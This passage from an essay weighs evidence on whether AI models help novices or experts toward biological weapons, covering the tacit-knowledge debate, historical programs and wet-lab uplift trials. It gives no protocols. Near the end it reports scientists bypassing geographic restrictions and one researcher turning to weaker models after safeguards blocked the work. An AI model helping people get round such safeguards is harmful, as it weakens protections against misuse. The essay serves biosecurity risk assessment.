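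Aum's failure proves little about what other groups could do. A reader who had worked with DNA commented under Olvera's essay that Aum had been freakishly incompetent, and pointed to the more methodical biological attack by followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh in Oregon in 1984. In a 2016 roundtable of reviews by Eden, Egert and colleagues, Philip Egert suggests that *Barriers to Bioweapons* could have included that case as the primitive opposite of the Soviet program. That would have made the book's record of small groups look less reassuring, at least for crude attacks.

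### The "de-skilling" essay

"De-skilling" is the idea that new technology lets untrained people do what once required experts. In an essay, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that people have predicted this for biological weapons since the 1980s, with each new genetic technique and now with AI. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, they overrate explicit knowledge and define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips that better tools could record.

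It describes several "reservoirs" of tacit knowledge. Personal knowledge is what an individual builds up over years, sometimes without realizing it. Communal knowledge is spread across a team, so no member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. A third reservoir is an organization's habits of working and reasoning, which can help people learn from each other or prevent it. A chatbot might pass on a tip that a scientist once wrote down, but it cannot give one user the shared knowledge of a team that has worked together for ten years.

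The essay also argues that novices cannot tell good advice from bad. A model's instructions may contain a serious error that an expert would catch and a beginner would follow. Even flawless instructions would be explicit knowledge, which the beginner would have to carry out by hand and adapt to local conditions. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans lend some support to the worry about errors in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), which found that models had often given novices wrong advice in a 2025 laboratory trial. But a developer can fix wrong advice by making a better model, so to the extent that errors held the novices back, the obstacle was not a lack of tacit knowledge.

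Finally, the essay argues that most assessments stop too early, because a dangerous organism is not yet a weapon. The later stages, which include production in quantity, testing and dissemination, require different skills, and a failure at any of them can ruin the earlier work. In both the American and Soviet programs, some agents failed at intermediate stages. An AI model that makes the first stage easier may therefore have little effect on whether anyone ends up with a weapon.

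### What this does to the mosaic argument

If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the public facts in the mosaic argument are not enough to build a weapon. Someone could collect every relevant document, connect them correctly, and still be unable to make the weapon, as the staff at Stepnogorsk were before the designers arrived. This reply applies more broadly than the argument from marginal risk, because it would hold even if a model were far better than a search engine at assembling the mosaic.

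However, the tacit knowledge argument shows only that text is insufficient, and text could still be very useful. Suppose that making a weapon takes both complete instructions and ten years of laboratory experience. A novice given the instructions by a model still couldn't make the weapon, but someone with that experience might then have everything they need. So if the argument is right, it shifts the worry from beginners to trained people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, but thinks that they would still have to do the experiments.

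### Can models put the skill into words?

Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier give a false sense of security. They break technical success down into elements that a language model can describe in words. They then discussed a virology task with three 2024 models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, all much less capable than current ones, and report that all three gave accurate guidance.

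Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist, who had no scientific training but learned difficult chemical syntheses from the internet and built a bomb. His notes show that, beyond following instructions, he chose between alternatives, worked around practical constraints and repeatedly dealt with unexpected problems. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses.

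Breivik's case is a real problem for the view that a novice needs years of working with an expert, but it doesn't show that tacit skill can be put into words. He had good written sources and still had to troubleshoot, so he seems to have acquired the skill through practice, as people usually do, but without a teacher. His is also a single case, which Brent and McKelvey chose because he succeeded. Nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up, although one success in many attempts is bad enough when the harm is on this scale.

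A chemical explosive may tell us little about biology, because complexity is only one source of difficulty. Living material varies and reacts to how people handle it, and, as Olvera explains, a trace of contamination that a chemist could usually ignore can multiply in a culture until it takes over. A biological procedure may therefore fail more often than a chemical one with more steps, for reasons the person doing it cannot see. Aum Shinrikyo's history supports this objection, since the cult failed with anthrax but killed people with a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. However, the two efforts may also have differed in staff and luck, which weakens the comparison.

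Similarly, the dialogues with models are evidence that a model can give advice an expert recognizes as correct, but not that a beginner could act on it.

### How long do the skills take to learn?

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), make a different reply on behalf of the biosecurity organization SecureBio. They accept that some tacit knowledge takes years to acquire, but object to treating all of it as one barrier. They arrange laboratory skills by how long a novice would need to learn them:

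| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to equipment, scale or local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the literature on tacit knowledge is mostly about the skills at the bottom of this table, while the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic ones. Many people have those basic skills. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, about 7,500 students enter the iGEM competition each year to engineer biological systems, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Many protocols also tolerate a fair amount of error, which is hard to reconcile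 with Olvera's description of biology as unforgiving.

The table is clearly better than arguing about tacit knowledge in general. It fits Stepnogorsk, where the staff spent three years on the sort of adaptation that Jia and colleagues say takes months to years. The student figures are weaker evidence, because most students have teachers, working equipment and no need to hide. They show that ordinary people can learn basic techniques, but not how quickly someone would learn them alone and in secret.

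The argument then depends on whether the simplest route requires only basic skills. No responsible scientist would prove this publicly, because that would require describing the route. Outsiders therefore have to trust or distrust specialists who cannot show their evidence, much like the people who challenged mosaic claims in court. Other specialists could, however, check Jia and colleagues' claim in private.

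If basic skills are common and sufficient, we might expect more attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in its modern history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them this way. But if the public is protected because skilled people rarely want to kill, a tool that gives those skills to people who do want to kill removes that protection.

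### Do state programs tell us about small groups?

Most of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from governments that wanted weapons an army could use. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book for Eden and colleagues' roundtable, criticizes it for never defining success. An army needs a weapon that it can aim, that has predictable effects and that spares its own troops. Someone who only wants to kill many people needs none of this, so Hymans infers that mass killing may be easier than making a battlefield weapon.

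Hymans's example is the 1979 leak of anthrax from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, which he says might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the town. By the book's account, the Soviets were still years away from large-scale testing of their anthrax weapon. Hymans also points out that the South African program, which the book counts as a failure, accomplished its main task of supplying weapons for assassinations.

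This objection is serious, but it removes only some of the obstacles. An attacker who doesn't care about aim can skip some of the later work, but still has to produce something dangerous. The material that leaked at Sverdlovsk came from a state facility with trained staff. Hymans himself dismisses the lone terrorist who makes a true weapon of mass destruction in a basement as "a complete Hollywood fantasy."

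A small group would also avoid some of the troubles that slowed the large programs, such as rivalry between ministries and the need to instruct a plant in another republic. But it would have fewer people to learn from, and it too would have to work in secret. The essay's claim that all the reservoirs of knowledge are necessary, and that no one person can have them all, seems too strong for small attacks. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher working for the US government, was solely responsible for the 2001 letters. If the FBI was right, one person was enough, but he was an expert with access to highly secure laboratories, so the case is little evidence that a novice could succeed.

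The historical record therefore gives strong reasons to doubt that a beginner with a complete set of documents could build a Soviet-style weapon, but weaker reasons to doubt that a patient, moderately trained person could do something smaller. The record also comes from a time when instructions were fixed once written. When an experiment failed at Stepnogorsk, the staff could not get an explanation by questioning a document, whereas a user can describe a failure to a model and get a suggestion within seconds. Good suggestions might shorten the months or years people spend adapting a process, though each attempt would still take as long as the organisms take to grow.

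Machines may also take over some of the skilled handwork. Pharmaceutical companies already use automated systems to repeat delicate operations. Even the most skeptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to make expertise easier to transfer eventually. For now, experts have to recalibrate these systems for each new task, so a novice who acquired one would still need an expert to set it up.

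## What happened when novices used AI in a real laboratory?

The work at Stepnogorsk predates chatbots, so the historical record cannot settle how much models help beginners. Researchers have since tested this directly in wet labs, where people handle living or chemical material. They give some beginners a model and others only the internet, and count how many in each group complete the work. Los Alamos National Laboratory published a small study of this kind in December 2025, and the nonprofit Active Site published a much larger one two months later.

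### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) studied ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each had to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. The task takes about three days, and participants could try again if they failed.

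On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the other group.

These results all suggest uplift, but ten people are too few to establish it. Even if the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this favorable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which may have hidden part of any real difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical significance and recommend that future studies focus on how models help or hinder people.

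In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could talk and see video. It frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched off.

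Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but nobody taught them biology. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

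The five tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though all the materials were low-risk. Three were "core" tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. Before the trial began, the researchers registered the share of people completing all three as their main measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

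| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four people with models and five without them completed the core tasks. If the models made no difference, a result at least this favorable to the models would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

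The best result for the models was in cell culture, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with them and 55.3% without. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a P value of 0.059 rather than below 0.05. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. But leaving out people who quit can unbalance randomly assigned groups. The researchers also tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

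Models also seem to have helped people get partway through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in molecular cloning.

### What a null result can show

A null result means that researchers found no statistically significant difference. How much it shows depends on the study's power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. But so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. If models had raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have missed the increase nearly two-thirds of the time.

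The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' chances of completion by about three quarters or more than doubling them. The trial therefore does not show that AI fails to help novices.

The trial is much more informative about large effects. If the planning assumption had been right, about 31 people in the AI group would have completed the core tasks, but only four did.

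Most forecasters had also expected higher completion rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% completion with the internet alone and 27% with AI models. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists, a small group, did worst with 30% and 40%. Their error resembles that of the weapons scientists Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, who at first called their own work easy.

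After learning the results, the median forecaster lowered the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated the risk they would assign if a repeat of the trial found 25% completion with newer models and 5% without, and their median answer was 0.7%. These numbers are guesses, but the forecasters stated in advance which results would change their minds, something Pozen found missing from the government's mosaic claims.

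Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is probably a better guide than the results for the core tasks, which only nine people completed. But the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for another. The model's estimated ratio for the core sequence is 1.32, even though slightly fewer novices with AI than without it completed that sequence.

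### YouTube and tacit knowledge

More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture without a mentor. The task was expected to be difficult for beginners, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

Videos may explain part of this success, because someone who cannot describe a movement in words can still film it for a beginner to copy. That supports Jia and colleagues' view that people can pick up basic manual techniques fairly quickly, and it weakens the claim that such skills pass only between people who work together. It also suggests that videos were a good alternative to the models. Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that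 models would have helped.

The participants may have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

Lack of manual skill is a weaker explanation for the failures in molecular cloning, because participants did part of that task on a computer. They had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before starting work at the bench. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, used the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts to work out where people had failed.

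Of the 77 participants in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original coding counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Twelve completed the task. On those figures, the success rate at the bench was 12 of 56, or about 21%, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used a right combination with a wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench. Counting only them, the success rate is 12 out of 29, or about 41%, nearly double the original rate.

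The true rate for the whole group may be lower. People who chose correctly may have been more careful at the bench, so the other 31 might have done worse even with the right materials. If all 31 would have failed anyway, the rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20%. Counting only the last attempt may also raise the figure, because someone who failed at the bench with the right materials and then switched to the wrong ones counts as having chosen wrongly.

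The 41% also describes only the AI group. Comparing the groups would require recoding the internet-only group's notebooks in the same way, and those might contain just as many wrong choices. Hong and colleagues found that the groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the original coding. Even if both groups chose equally badly, bad advice could still explain why the models gave their users no advantage, because a good model should have put its users ahead on a computer task.

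Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. If a newer model had led all 60 people to the right materials and method, and 41% of them had succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. At a 20% success rate, the number would still be 12. Even the higher figure would not have transformed the main result. Only 18% of the AI group succeeded at virus production, so unless the newer model helped with that too, at most 18% could have completed all three core tasks.

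### How realistic was the trial?

Unlike an attacker, the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some tasks and separated them from each other. But the participants could not ask questions on forums, study the tasks at home, or continue after eight weeks, all of which an attacker could do.

In a post published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors warns that such trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, partly because people are slow to learn how to use them well. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the author proposes new trials about every six months. The forecasters expected little change from a repeat in 2026, with a median forecast of 7% completion in the AI group. Most of them predicted the first trial badly, so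 their forecast is a poor substitute for running another.

### Are novices the right people to test?

Some people in biosecurity think trials should concentrate on experts. A trained biologist knows what to ask a model, can recognize a wrong answer, and already has the manual skills that a beginner lacks, so experts may benefit from a new model long before novices do. If regulators wait for a trial to show that novices can do dangerous work, experts may by then have had the same help for years. Aum Shinrikyo's specialists and the biodefense researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters also had training.

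The case for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could (the numbers here are invented). A population of 300 million would contain 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 trained biologists would contain 0.2 on average. A biologist would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal risks. That ratio is conceivable if novices have almost no chance of succeeding, but in that case a model that gives them even a small chance could add a lot of risk.

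*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who said that AI's chief threat was lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Given how the virologists' forecasts turned out, the experts' fears are weak evidence of what novices can do.

The claim that experts "gain more" is also ambiguous. Novices can improve by a large factor, as those in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues did, because they start from so little. An expert whose performance only doubles may still end up much closer than a novice to being able to do something dangerous.

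### What developers have found about experts

The public evidence on experts comes mostly from AI companies and concerns written work. In OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, experts with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

More recent models appear to help experts more. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports trials with biologists who had doctorates. The protocols they wrote with a model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those written with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best protocols were not fully viable.

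Models still made mistakes that experts would catch. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored 43.8% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, while experts scored 54%. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so this gap may have closed.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty," that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

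The first judgment may be consistent with the Active Site trial, because the trial used models more than a year older and many of its participants had less than a basic technical background in biology. Anthropic was also judging what could happen, whereas the trial counted completed tasks. A model can speed up an expert's work without replacing the expert, so the second judgment does not mean that experts gain little.

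A wet-lab trial with experts would test this better than written plans. According to METR's post, such trials are difficult because experts are harder to recruit than students and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Experts also differ so much from one another that a trial might have to compare each person's work with and without a model.

### Scientists who already use Claude

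Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The scientists had bypassed controls such as Anthropic's geographic restrictions. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, since the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines.

The amount of help varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models because safeguards blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In another case, a customer of an unauthorized reseller had the newer Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research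 efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, cautioned that nobody could tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons program (quoted in Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The secrecy might be a warning sign, or the scientists might simply have wanted the best tools for their careers.

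The cases suggest that trained scientists find models useful enough to go to some trouble for them. They are weak evidence on whether experts gain more than novices, because a search of activity linked to state institutions will mostly find scientists. They also don't measure uplift, since Anthropic could see what the scientists asked Claude to do but not what they would have accomplished without it. For example, the scientist who got a grant application in an hour might have written an equally good one alone in a month.
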